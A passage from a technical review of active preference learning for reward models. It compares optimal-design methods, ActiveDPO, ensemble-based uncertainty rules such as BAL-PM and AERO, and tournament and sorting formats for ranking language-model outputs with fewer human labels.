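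Their method, ODPO, first computes the feature difference for every pair of outputs that share a prompt. A standard optimisation algorithm, Frank–Wolfe, then finds the share of the label budget that each pair should get. Labelers judge each pair in proportion to its share, and the developers fit the weights once, at the end.

For a budget of $T$ labels, Scheid and colleagues prove that their design's expected simple regret is at most roughly $30\,d/\sqrt{T}$, times the square root of a logarithm. They also prove that, for some set of outputs and some weights, every method has a regret of at least $d\,e^{-5}/(4\sqrt{T})$. Both bounds shrink at the same rate as labels accumulate, so they call the design close to optimal. But the constants differ by a factor of about 18,000. With 16 features, the upper bound doesn't drop below 2, the largest regret that their assumptions allow, until the budget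 reaches about a million labels. The proof establishes that quadrupling the number of labels roughly halves the regret, but the bounds are too far apart for a developer to work out how many labels to buy.

The guarantee also requires at least $d^2$ labels for $d$ features. With 33,000 labels, it covers at most about 180 features, but the last layer of a language model usually has thousands. Scheid and colleagues prove bounds for ODPO but don't test it, so their paper doesn't show how it compares with random pairing on real outputs.

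Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, describe a case in which choosing prompts at random does badly. In a simplified version, there are 1,000 prompts with two answers each, and people rate every answer they see. In 999 prompts, one answer is practical and the other is consoling. In the last prompt, one is a joke and the other is consoling. Random choice shows people the joke once in a thousand questions on average, so the reward model's weight for humour stays uncertain for a long time. The optimal design devotes half of all questions to the last prompt. The error bound grows with the number of prompts under random choice but doesn't depend on it under the optimal design. There is much less to gain when the features are spread evenly across the pool, and Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that random choice is known to be competitive there.

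Their method, Dope, handles questions with $K$ answers instead of two. A person rates every answer in one version and ranks all $K$ in the other. The rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists. Under this model, a person picks the top answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, then repeats the process with the remaining answers until all are ranked.

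A labeler's ranking brings in several feature differences at once. A question with four answers has six, and a design can't include one without the other five. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore treat each question as a block, which contributes the sum of the outer products of all its differences to $M$. They prove that the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem still holds for such blocks. The design is then a list of probabilities, one per question, and software samples questions with those probabilities until the budget runs out.

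For ratings, Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the largest squared prediction error for any question shrinks in proportion to $d^2/n$ after $n$ questions, apart from logarithmic factors. For rankings, the bound has an extra factor of $K^6$, which is 4,096 for four answers. The bound therefore gets worse as rankings get longer, even though a person who ranks four answers supplies more information than one who compares two. They trace much of this factor to a result they borrowed, and say that it may be looser than necessary.

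Their experiments measured how many pairs of answers the fitted model put in the wrong order. The table shows how many ranked questions Dope needed to match the lowest error of its closest competitors.

| Test | Questions and answers | Features | Closest competitors | Dope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 400 questions, 4 answers | 36 | 100 | 60 |
| Nectar dataset | 2,000 questions, 5 answers | 100 | 500 | 150 |
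| Anthropic dataset | 2,000 questions, 2 answers | 36 | 1,000 | 300 |

The last row is the most relevant to choosing pairs. Each question had two answers, so each ranking was a single label, and random choice was one of the closest competing methods. A 70% saving compared with random choice would be large in any labelling project.

But no person gave these labels. For the two real datasets, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a Plackett–Luce model to the recorded human preferences and drew new answers from it. The simulated judges therefore followed the rule that the method assumes, and their preferences depended only on 36 or 100 features. They could also answer the same question many times with independent errors, unlike a person who remembers her last answer. The test counted errors on the same questions that the method had chosen from, so it doesn't show how well the model scores answers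 to new prompts. The 70% is best read as what the design saves when all of its assumptions are true.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a more adaptive version and saw no benefit from it when each question had two answers, which supports making the whole design in advance.

### Is a wide interval worth narrowing?

D-optimal and G-optimal designs both aim to narrow confidence intervals. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, argue that width is the wrong target if the reward model is meant to predict which of two outputs people prefer. For that purpose, the interval for the score difference only needs to exclude zero.

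Partway through labelling, one pair of outputs might have an estimated score difference of 2.0, with an interval from 0.5 to 3.5, and another an estimated difference of 0.2, with an interval from −0.3 to 0.7. The winner of the second pair is still in doubt because its interval includes zero, whereas the first pair's interval lies entirely above zero, so its winner is already clear. Selecting the pair with the widest interval would nevertheless mean asking people about the first pair, whose interval is three times as wide.

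Zhao and Jun propose a greedy rule that picks the pair with the largest remaining uncertainty, which they define as half the width of the interval minus the size of the estimate. This is 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5 for the first pair and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the second, so the rule picks the second. A negative value means that the interval excludes zero.

They also alter the G-optimal design in the same spirit. If $\lambda$ is the share of labels given to each pair and $H(\lambda)$ is the resulting Fisher information per label, the new design solves

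$$\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{z}\;\frac{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1}z}{(\theta^\top z)^2}$$

The numerator is the variance from the G-optimal design, and the denominator is the square of the true score difference. A pair with a difference of 0.1 needs an interval ten times narrower than a pair with a difference of 1, which takes about a hundred times as much information.

In theory, the greedy rule can save many labels. Zhao and Jun consider $d$ pairs, each of which tests a different feature. The true score difference is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is a small number $\epsilon$. A rule based on width selects all the pairs almost equally often until the last one is settled, which takes on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels. The greedy rule drops each easy pair once its winner is clear and needs on the order of $d+1/\epsilon^2$ labels. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon=0.1$, these expressions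 equal 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

It is debatable whether those labels are well used. A score difference of 0.1 means that people prefer the better output 52.5% of the time, and half of the 200 labels go towards finding out which output that is. Picking the wrong one gives a simple regret, the measure Scheid and colleagues use, of only 0.1. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model has to do more than identify the best output. A model could identify the best of three outputs and still confuse the second with the third, which would not affect simple regret. They are right about the measure, but this doesn't show that near-ties should get most of the labels. When people disagree, repeatedly comparing near-ties can also change which output the fitted model ranks first.

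The altered design also depends on the true weights, so the procedure must estimate them as it goes. Zhao and Jun begin with a warm-up based on a G-optimal design and fit a first estimate. In each later round, they compute a new design, collect labels, refit, and remove the pairs whose estimated score difference exceeds a threshold that halves every round. When no pairs remain, people label the entire selection again, and the final model uses only these new labels. This second labeling is needed because the confidence interval in the proof is valid only if earlier answers did not influence which pairs were chosen. It requires roughly as many labels as the earlier rounds combined.

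Zhao and Jun prove an upper bound on the number of labels this procedure needs. The bound's main term reflects how hard the given pairs are, and it matches a lower bound for any method with the same reliability up to a constant factor that depends on the largest score difference. The factor is about 1.2 if no difference exceeds 2 and about 7 if differences reach 4. This match is much tighter than in the work of Scheid and colleagues, but it covers only the main term. The full bound also includes the warm-up, which dominates at any realistic scale. For 100 pairs with 15 features, the warm-up formula gives more than six million labels at 95% confidence. In their experiment of that size, Zhao and Jun used a practical version with a warm-up of 75 labels.

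### What the altered rule gains

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on human preferences that Anthropic had collected on helpful and harmless answers. They computed features with a small language model, Gemma 2, kept that model fixed, and trained only the final weights. The software requested labels in batches of 50, and the results are averages over 50 runs. The labels were real human judgments, revealed when a rule selected a pair, so this is better evidence than an experiment with simulated judges. But each pair had only one recorded label, so the experiment could not collect a second judgment of the same pair.

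The greedy rule led to more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than all five alternatives, which included random choice and D-optimal design. D-optimal design did well early and then nearly stopped improving. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pair with the smallest estimated score difference, started slowly and ended close to the greedy rule. A possible explanation is that the formula for remaining uncertainty depends on both the width of the intervals and the estimated score difference. The width determines the choice early on, when the intervals are wide, and the estimated difference determines it once they narrow.

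Zhao and Jun say that D-optimal design plateaus because it doesn't use the labels it has collected. That doesn't quite fit their formula for the method, which calculates $p(1-p)$ from the current estimate of the weights, and that estimate depends on the labels. The plateau may have more to do with the determinant, which gives equal weight to precision in every direction, including directions that no longer affect which output is preferred in any pair.

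A second test came closer to how developers use a reward model. Another language model wrote eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and each trained reward model selected the answer it scored highest. Two larger reward models then scored the selected answers. By both sets of scores, the greedy rule did better than all five alternatives at each of three label budgets. Its advantage was smaller over D-optimal design than over some of the others, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. The evidence that the greedy rule is better than random choice or D-optimal design is therefore consistent in direction but modest.

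Zhao and Jun tested the design with rounds separately on artificial data, using 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones with score differences below 0.1. They counted a pair as settled when its estimated difference exceeded the estimated uncertainty. Their design had settled the most pairs after about 10,000 labels and again after 20,000. However, the design aims to maximise exactly this count, and 10,000 labels for 100 pairs is an average of 100 per pair, far more than labelling projects collect. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than every other method in this test, which is a more useful result. The hard pairs all shared one direction besides the one that determined the scores, so selecting only close pairs produced repeated comparisons along that direction and left the rest unexplored.

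Interval width remains the right target when the aim is to estimate win rates. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on live human votes, is an example. Its developers published a sampling rule in 2024 that picks a pair of models with probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the interval around that pair's win rate. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. If two pairs have equally variable results, and one has 25 votes and the other 400, the rule picks the first about 60 times as often. New models appear so often because they have few votes against any other model. Zhao and Jun's objection is weaker here, because visitors to a leaderboard may want to know whether a model wins 60% or 90% of the time, and knowing only that the interval excludes a tie doesn't tell them that.

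### When the features move

All of these designs treat the features as fixed. Zhao and Jun froze the language model and trained only the final weights, partly so that changes in the network wouldn't interfere with their bounds. When developers train a whole reward model, its features change with every update. Suppose the initial network gives two answers the same features because it has not learned to detect the bad advice in one of them. The difference $z$ is then zero, so a design based on these features will never select the pair, even though that comparison might have taught the network the distinction.

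Scheid and colleagues prove that if prompts arrive one at a time, any selection rule that must choose a pair from each prompt before seeing the next has a worst-case regret above a fixed level, however many prompts there are. In their construction, all the prompts but the last offer pairs that differ in one feature, say practicality. The last prompt offers a pair that differs only in warmth. The earlier labels are useless for that pair, and a single label can't reliably settle which of its two outputs is better. If developers gather all the prompts first, they can collect many labels for the last one.

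When the network is changing, developers can recompute the last-layer features between batches and make a new design from them. This keeps the mathematics of the linear case, but it treats the earlier layers as fixed when choosing comparisons. A more thorough approach replaces the features with the gradient of each output's score, which lists how much the score would change if each parameter in the network changed slightly. For a linear reward, the gradient is the feature list, so the older designs are a special case.

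Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, apply this idea to a language model that trains by DPO. Since DPO has no separate reward model, the gradients come from the model that the developers want to improve. For a pair of answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to prompt $x$, the rule computes

$$\big\|\nabla r(x,y_1)-\nabla r(x,y_2)\big\|_{V^{-1}}$$

and picks the pair with the largest value. The matrix $V$ is the sum of the outer products of the gradient differences for the pairs already chosen. A pair gets a low value if its gradient difference points in a direction that earlier pairs have covered. The definition of $V$ uses the current model's gradients for the old pairs as well, so past comparisons count according to what they would teach the network as it is now.

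In each round, the current model first writes new pairs of answers to every prompt, so the candidates improve along with the model. The software then fills a batch one pair at a time, adding each choice to $V$ before making the next. Otherwise, the batch could consist of many near-copies of the most uncertain pair. People label the batch, and the developers train the model on it by DPO.

A full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, which would make $V$ too large to use. Lin and colleagues compute gradients only for a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, which reduces the number of entries to 1–2% of the full model's. They then multiply each gradient by a random matrix to compress it to a fixed number of entries, such as 8,192, while roughly preserving the angles and distances between gradients. They also scale every gradient to the same magnitude. Longer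 answers tend to have smaller gradients, so without scaling the rule would tend to select short answers, even for questions where people may want more detail.

The rule is based on a bound on the error of the estimated score difference, and this bound is small when the quantity above is small. Lin and colleagues prove the bound for fully connected networks that are wide enough and trained with an extra penalty term, and argue that the conclusion carries over to the transformers they train. The practical rule also departs from the proof by scaling and compressing the gradients, so the case for it depends mostly on experiments. Lin and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier selection methods across several language models and datasets, judged by the win rates and reward scores of the trained models.

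ActiveDPO's rule still measures only width. It leaves out $p(1-p)$, and so doesn't account for whether the winner of a pair is already clear. Zhao and Jun's objection therefore applies to it as much as to the designs with fixed features. Their correction would be easy to write down, since the model's estimated score difference is available for every pair. But the choice of pairs would then depend on that estimate, which may be unreliable early in training, when the model has seen few labels.

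The pairs are selected using one model's gradients, so the selection is specific to that model. Lin and colleagues consider this an advantage and argue that different language models need different comparisons. It is also a drawback for a developer who wants to reuse the labelled dataset on a later model, because the selected pairs, unlike random ones, are tailored to the old model's weaknesses.

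## How can a system tell a close contest from its own ignorance?

A reward model can give an output a 50% chance of winning either because labelers are evenly split or because it lacks relevant data. Suppose labelers have compared practical steps with consolations hundreds of times and chosen each half the time. One more label would hardly change the model's 50% prediction. Now suppose that one of the sixteen lists for the career prompt advises the user to resign tomorrow, and that no earlier label involved such advice. The model may predict 50% here too, but a few labels might move that figure to 10% or 90%.

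Uncertainty about the resignation list is epistemic, meaning that more labels can remove it. Statisticians call the even split over consolations aleatoric uncertainty. More labels cannot remove it, whether labelers split because they want different things or because each of them finds the choice hard.

A system can separate the two cases by comparing the predictions of several plausible models, but not from a single prediction. Suppose two reward models fit the existing labels equally well. One gives the resignation list a 10% chance of beating the practical list, and the other gives it 90%. Both give practical steps a 50% chance against consolations. The average prediction is therefore 50% for both pairs. Entropy, which measures how unpredictable a result is, is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty, so the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit for both pairs. A rule that selects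 pairs for high entropy, or for even contests as some tournament pairings do, ranks them equally.

The difference appears in the entropy of each model's own prediction. A chance of 10% or 90% has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and a chance of 50% has 1 bit. Subtracting these from the entropy of the average leaves 0.53 bits for the resignation list and 0 for the consolations. This quantity is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model. For $K$ equally credible models with predictions $p_1,\dots,p_K$, it is

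$$I=H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}p_k\Big)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}H(p_k),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Bayes' rule gives the same number. Before the label, the two models are equally likely to be right, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the resignation list wins, the model that gave it a 90% chance becomes nine times as credible as the other, and if the list loses, the reverse happens. Either way, 0.47 bits remain, so the label removes 0.53 bits. When both models predict 50%, they stay equally credible whatever the labeler picks.

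| Predictions of the two models | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 40% and 60% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 49% and 51% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0003 |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1% and 21% | 11% | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The second and last rows both have a gap of 20 points, but the last has three times the mutual information because a win would make one model 21 times as credible as the other. If the models differ only slightly and the reward is linear in fixed features, picking the pair with the most mutual information is much the same as building a D-optimal design from Fisher information one pair at a time.

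### Where the plausible models come from

Nobody can list every reward model that fits a set of labels, so developers work with a sample. They usually use an ensemble, a handful of networks that start from different random weights and often train on different resamples of the labels. Training should bring the networks' predictions together where labels are plentiful, but the predictions should differ where there are no labels, because there they depend on the random starting weights.

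Training several copies of a large language model takes a lot of compute. An ensemble needs much less if it freezes one language model, computes its features for each output once, and trains several small networks, or heads, on those features. Osband and colleagues generalised ensembles by introducing epistemic neural networks, which take a random number or vector as input alongside the text. Each value of this extra input gives a different plausible reward function. In an ordinary ensemble, the extra input is the number of the member. Google DeepMind used epistemic networks in a 2026 experiment on choosing pairs of outputs to compare.

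A Laplace approximation needs only one trained reward model. It uses the Hessian $H$, a matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the weights move away from their fitted values. The plausible weights then approximately follow a normal distribution centred on the fitted values, with covariance $H^{-1}$, and each draw serves as another plausible reward model. The Hessian of a network with 70 million weights would have about five thousand trillion entries, so developers usually compute it for the last layer alone. For a last layer with 512 weights, it has about 262,000 entries.

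Frozen features limit these lower-compute methods just as they limit optimal designs. If the network gives two outputs nearly the same features, every head predicts about 50% and the mutual information is close to zero, so a lack of data looks like a close contest.

### Disagreement as a selection rule

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues chose pairs by ensemble disagreement, though they would have preferred to use the expected value of the information in each label. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* treats their rule as a count of votes. If a share $q$ of the reward models predicts that the first clip wins, the disagreement is $q(1-q)$. On that reading, three models can produce only a unanimous vote or a two-to-one split, so the rule sorts pairs into two groups. Counting votes also gives the same disagreement when two models put the first clip's chance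 of winning at 49% and 51% as when they put it at 10% and 90%.

The experiments that replaced this rule with random choice used labels generated by a program, 700 for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game. The program always preferred the clip with the higher true reward and reported a tie if the rewards were equal. Because its labels were always consistent, the experiments couldn't show whether disagreement separates missing data from human noise. The paper presents the results as learning curves and doesn't name the tasks in which disagreement did worse than random choice. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, judged from the curves that disagreement did better in about three quarters of the tasks. In the simulated robot arm experiments in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), disagreement helped in some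 tasks, particularly opening a drawer, and made no difference in others.

Gleave and Irving tested whether the rule works for language models, using human comparisons of Reddit post summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected at OpenAI. The dataset already contained all 92,858 labels, but the software revealed one only when a rule selected it. At each step, the software drew 16 comparisons at random and the rule picked one, up to a total of 4,096 picks. The ensemble consisted of copies of a language model with 417 million parameters, each with a new random last layer and its own resample of the labels.

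Three ways of choosing comparisons did not significantly outperform random choice: picking the one with the most variable predictions, picking the one with a prediction closest to 50%, and drawing a random member of the ensemble and taking the comparison it scored highest. Gleave and Irving suspect that people often disagree on comparisons near 50%, so aleatoric uncertainty outweighed epistemic uncertainty. But the ensemble should have solved that problem, so its failure needed another explanation.

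The researchers trained a model on the whole dataset and drew artificial labels from its predictions, so they knew the true probability for every comparison. If disagreement among an ensemble's members measures missing data, it should be greatest where the ensemble's prediction is furthest from the truth. The rank correlation between disagreement and this error was only 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. The averaged predictions were still well calibrated, meaning that results with a predicted chance of 70% happened about 70% of the time. But calibration concerns total uncertainty, so good calibration doesn't guarantee that an ensemble can separate close contests from missing data.

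Gleave and Irving blame the copies' shared starting point. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it keeps the network close to its pretrained state, but this also keeps the copies close to one another. They suggest training several smaller language models from scratch, or using ensembles with thousands of members. Their test may also have left any rule only a few points of accuracy to gain. With all 92,858 labels, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with the labelers on only about 62% of test comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

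### Batches full of the same question

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, also blame poor uncertainty estimates for such results, and point to a further problem with collecting labels in batches. Suppose a batch contains ten near-copies of the resignation pair. The first label removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty. The second removes only 0.21 on average, because the first has already made one model nine times as credible as the other. All ten together can remove at most the 1 bit present at the start, but a rule that scores each pair separately before any answers come in gives them a total of 5.3 bits. Scoring a batch exactly would require considering every combination of answers, and a batch of 320 labels has $2^{320}$ combinations.

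Such repetition is likely in the Reddit data because the 92,858 comparisons cover only about 14,000 posts. A post on which the reward models disagree therefore usually has several high-scoring comparisons. When Melo and colleagues selected batches of 320 by mutual information alone, only about 70% of the posts in a batch were distinct, and the first batch sometimes repeated a post more than ten times. Repetition is a less convincing explanation for Gleave and Irving's result, because their software chose each comparison from 16 random ones, which would rarely include the same post twice.

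Melo and colleagues' method, BAL-PM, adds a reward for variety. It picks the comparison with the largest value of

$$\hat U(x,y_1,y_2)+\beta\Big[\log D(x)-\tfrac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat U$ is the mutual information. $D(x)$ is twice the distance from the prompt to its 13th-nearest neighbour in the language model's feature space, and $n(x)$ is the number of prompts within half of $D(x)$ that the rule has already selected. The function $\psi$, the digamma function, grows roughly like a logarithm. Isolated prompts therefore start with a bonus, and every prompt loses value as the rule selects others near it. In the experiments, $\beta$ was 0.01 and $d$ was 1, so the first selected neighbour lowers a prompt's value by 0.01, the second by 0.005 and the third by 0.0033.

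The software updates these counts after each choice within a batch, which takes very little computation. The mutual information stays fixed until the whole batch is labeled. BAL-PM's bonus depends only on the prompts, whereas ActiveDPO's rule compares outputs.

The labels were human judgments already stored in the dataset. The reward models were small heads on a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters. Melo and colleagues measured the average log-probability that the ensemble assigned to held-out labels. BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random choice to reach the same level on Reddit summaries. The reduction was similar with frozen models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. Choosing by mutual information without the bonus did no better than random choice on Reddit at any of these sizes.

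The paper also reports a saving of 68% on summaries of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The news data contain only 2,284 comparisons and served purely as a test, so the saving was in Reddit labels. A reward model trained on Reddit labels reached a given level on news summaries with 68% fewer of them. This is weak evidence of how many labels the rule would save in a project to label news summaries.

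A reward model trained on 24,000 labels selected by BAL-PM was about as good as one trained on all 92,858. If BAL-PM still needs 33% fewer labels than random choice at that point, random choice would have needed about 36,000 for the same result, so more than half of the dataset was redundant under either method.

In another experiment, Melo and colleagues kept the bonus for variety but replaced mutual information with the entropy of the average prediction, which mixes uncertainty from close contests with uncertainty from missing data. This version did much worse. Labelers in such datasets typically agree only 60–75% of the time, so a rule that favors unpredictable results will often choose comparisons that people can't settle. This result is stronger evidence that the distinction matters than any experiment with a judge that always gives the same answer to the same comparison.

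The saving in labels does not count a further 33,083 human judgments, more than the number BAL-PM selected, which Melo and colleagues used to decide when to stop each training run and to tune settings such as $\beta$. Every rule had the same validation set, so the comparison between them is fair, but a project with a small label budget would not have such a set. They also did not train a language-model policy on the resulting reward models, and checked the link between better predictions and a better policy only in a toy problem where prompts and outputs were numbers between 0 and 1. They acknowledge that the bonus could favour nonsensical prompts if these are scattered across the feature space.

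### Uncertainty about outputs that don't matter

The outputs with the most epistemic uncertainty may be ones no sensible policy would produce. A reward model's score for a list that switches to Latin halfway through may be very uncertain, but learning the exact score would hardly help anyone choose career advice. Several methods therefore balance information against quality. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) chooses policies that maximise expected reward plus a multiple of the mutual information. It proves that the total reward lost while learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the average loss per comparison shrinks.

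*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) tests a practical mixture of selection rules on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The policy generates several outputs for a prompt. The method then randomly draws one plausible set of weights for the reward model's last layer, using a Laplace approximation, and the output that scores highest under those weights becomes the first member of the pair. A setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 controls the choice of rival. At 0, the method picks the rival whose chance of winning is most uncertain across the plausible weights. At 1, it favours a rival with a high predicted score.

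PairRM, an existing preference model, supplied the labels in place of people. The reward model was retrained after every 200 labels, and the table shows its accuracy on held-out comparisons.

| Choice of pair | 1,400 labels, average of three runs | 3,500 labels, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| $\alpha=0$ | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| $\alpha=0.2$ | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | 59.7% | 61.6% |
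| $\alpha=0.8$ | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| $\alpha=1$ | 59.3% | 63.5% |

Cercola and colleagues describe their best results as improvements of 6% and 14%, which are gains of 3.6 and 8.6 percentage points, each for the best of five settings. All five settings beat random choice at both budgets, which is encouraging, but the results are noisy. Random choice did slightly worse with 3,500 labels than with 1,400, although more data should help. The smaller test used 500 comparisons, so its accuracy figures have a standard error of about 2 percentage points from chance alone.

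The larger experiment also gives little support for seeking epistemic uncertainty. Of the five settings, the one that chose the most uncertain rival had the lowest accuracy, and the one that ignored this uncertainty when choosing the rival had the highest. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration helps less once the reward model has seen enough data. The uncertainty estimate may also be too narrow. Training changed about 6 million weights in the last two layers, but the Laplace approximation covered only about 512 of them and treated the rest as known.

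*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses epistemic uncertainty to decide whether a prompt needs an outside label. The policy writes 20 outputs for each prompt, and each reward model in an ensemble scores them. If most of the reward models give the same output the top score, the ensemble labels a pair itself, choosing the pair whose winner it predicts most confidently. If the top scores are spread across different outputs, an outside judge labels a pair consisting of one model's top-scoring output and the output whose predicted score difference from it varies most across the ensemble. The ensemble's labels train only the policy, because training the reward models on them would reinforce the ensemble's mistakes.

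For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, AERO used 31,500 labels from the judge, while ordinary DPO on random pairs used 64,000. AERO's model also did better on an automatic test of instruction following, winning 15.3% of comparisons, while the DPO model won 12.9%. AERO needed fewer judge labels partly because it also used labels that didn't come from the judge, so Singhal and colleagues ran a control on another small model, sending the same share of prompts to the judge but choosing them at random. The original version did better in all three pairs of runs, which suggests that disagreement identified prompts where a judge's label was more useful.

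AERO is also designed to exclude close contests. It drops any pair for which the average entropy of the individual predictions exceeds 0.6 nats, the entropy of a prediction of 29% or 71%. A poorly trained ensemble may predict about 50% for nearly everything, and the filter would then discard the pairs that most need labels. Removing the filter made only a small difference, but the judge in that experiment was a fixed reward model that always gives the same answer about the same pair, so there was no human noise for the filter to remove.

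## Can a tournament rank outputs with fewer comparisons?

The selection rules that measure uncertainty need at least one trained reward model, but a tournament organiser can decide who plays next using only the results so far. Suppose a developer wants to rank 100 answers the policy wrote to the career prompt. Even if labelers always picked the better output, the usual tournament formats would differ widely in how many comparisons they take and in what they show about the ranking.

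| Format | Comparisons for 100 outputs | What it finds with perfect labelers |
|---|---|---|
| Round robin: every output meets every other | 4,950 | The full order |
| Knockout: the loser of each match drops out | 99 | The best output |
| Swiss: outputs with similar running scores meet, and nobody drops out | 50 per round, or 350 for seven rounds | The best and the worst, with rough groups in between |
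| Sorting | At least 525 | The full order |

No sorting method can guarantee a full ranking of 100 outputs in fewer than 525 comparisons. The outputs have 100! possible orders, a number with 158 digits. Each comparison has two possible results, so none is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining orders, and narrowing them to one takes 525 halvings.

A knockout needs few comparisons because it identifies only the best output. The losing finalist is the second-best output only about half the time, since the winner may have knocked out the second-best earlier. Finding the second-best for certain takes up to six more matches among the outputs that lost to the winner.

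A Swiss tournament pairs outputs at random in the first round and pairs outputs with equal scores in each later round. After seven rounds with 100 outputs, one has won all its matches and one has lost them all. But about 55 have won three or four, so the tournament has barely separated them.

### What one wrong answer costs

Formats that save comparisons do so by relying more heavily on each answer. In a round robin, a wrong answer changes two outputs' totals by one win out of 99. In a knockout, it eliminates an output for good. An output that wins each match with a 70% chance survives seven rounds only 8% of the time. If nine people judge each match and the majority decides, the chance of winning a match rises to 90% and the chance of surviving all seven to 48%. The knockout then takes 891 labels and still loses the output more often than not. (The fixed 70% is a simplification, because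 a strong output would meet mostly weaker ones in the early rounds.)

Repeating matches often enough can guarantee a good winner. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, a survey from 2018, describes an algorithm by Falahatgar and colleagues called KNOCKOUT. Except with a small probability $\delta$, it finds an output that no other output beats more than $50\%+\epsilon$ of the time. For $K$ outputs, the number of labels it needs grows in proportion to

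$$\frac{K}{\epsilon^2}\Big(1+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

With 100 outputs, a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, this expression equals about 40,000, ignoring constants. The guarantee also requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. A population whose preferences form a majority cycle breaks this condition.

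The schedule also affects the strongest player's chance of winning. *Random Knockout Tournaments* (2016) proves for a special case that this chance is highest when everyone plays in each round and lowest when each round has only one match. If each round is one match between two randomly drawn remaining players, the winner of a 100-player tournament plays about eight matches on average, compared with at most seven in a full bracket. A counterexample in the same paper shows that full rounds are not always best.

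A mistaken comparison does less harm in a Swiss tournament than in a knockout. An output that wrongly loses misses one point, but it is then compared with weaker outputs and can move back up the ranking.

### Sorting with unreliable labelers

Quicksort picks one output at random, the pivot, and has labelers compare every other output with it. The losers form one group and the winners another, and the procedure repeats inside each group until every group has at most one member. Outputs in different groups are never compared with each other, so if a labeler mistakenly prefers a weak output to the pivot, that output ends up ranked above every output in the lower group, including many that people would have preferred to it.

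*Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2015) analyzes how much such mistakes add to a ranking's displacement, the total distance of the outputs from their true ranks. After one run of Quicksort, the displacement is at most twice the sum of the rank distances between the pairs that labelers misordered. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people seldom misjudge outputs that are far apart, so the most damaging mistakes are the rarest. If the gaps between neighbouring scores are all about the same size, the displacement grows only in proportion to the number of outputs. No method that compares each pair at most once can improve on that rate.

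The constants in the proof make its bound weak. For 200 outputs whose neighbours are 0.2 apart on average, the bound on expected displacement is 12,000, not far below the displacement of about 13,300 for a random order. In simulations, displacement grew more slowly with noise than the bound does.

For practical use, Maystre and Grossglauser recommend sorting repeatedly until the label budget runs out, discarding the resulting rankings, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the answers. Sorting then only decides which pairs people compare, and later answers can correct earlier mistakes. Sorting also takes almost no computation. With 1,000 items, it chose the next pair in less than a hundred-thousandth of a second, while two rules that maximise expected information took 40 and 71 seconds.

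One of their tests used real preferences from an existing dataset, in which 5,000 people had each ranked ten of 100 kinds of sushi, giving 225,000 pairwise results. When a rule selected a pair, the software drew one of the recorded results for that pair. From about 1,000 comparisons onwards, repeated sorting did as well as the rules that maximise information and noticeably better than random choice. Uncertainty sampling, which favours close contests, got worse as the number of comparisons grew because it kept selecting a few pairs whose items were hard to tell apart.

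A larger test ranked 6,120 animated images, with labels drawn from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. Mergesort, another sorting algorithm, needed about half as many comparisons as choosing pairs at random to reach the same displacement. Maystre and Grossglauser also tried comparing each image with its two closest neighbours in estimated score. After a million comparisons, this rule's displacement was more than five times that of random choice. Swiss pairing also matches close neighbours, so it may rank poorly too if used alone.

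*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) analyses an adaptive method that chooses opponents at random instead of looking for close matches. In each round, every output whose place is still in doubt is compared with another drawn at random from all the others, and the software counts its wins. Once an output's win rate is clearly on one side of a chosen boundary, such as the one between the top ten and the rest, the software stops testing it. Borderline outputs therefore get the most labels, but because opponents remain random, the win rate estimates the Borda score, and the method aims at the Borda ranking even when people disagree. In a Swiss tournament, an output faces stronger opponents as it wins, so a plain count of wins doesn't estimate the Borda score.

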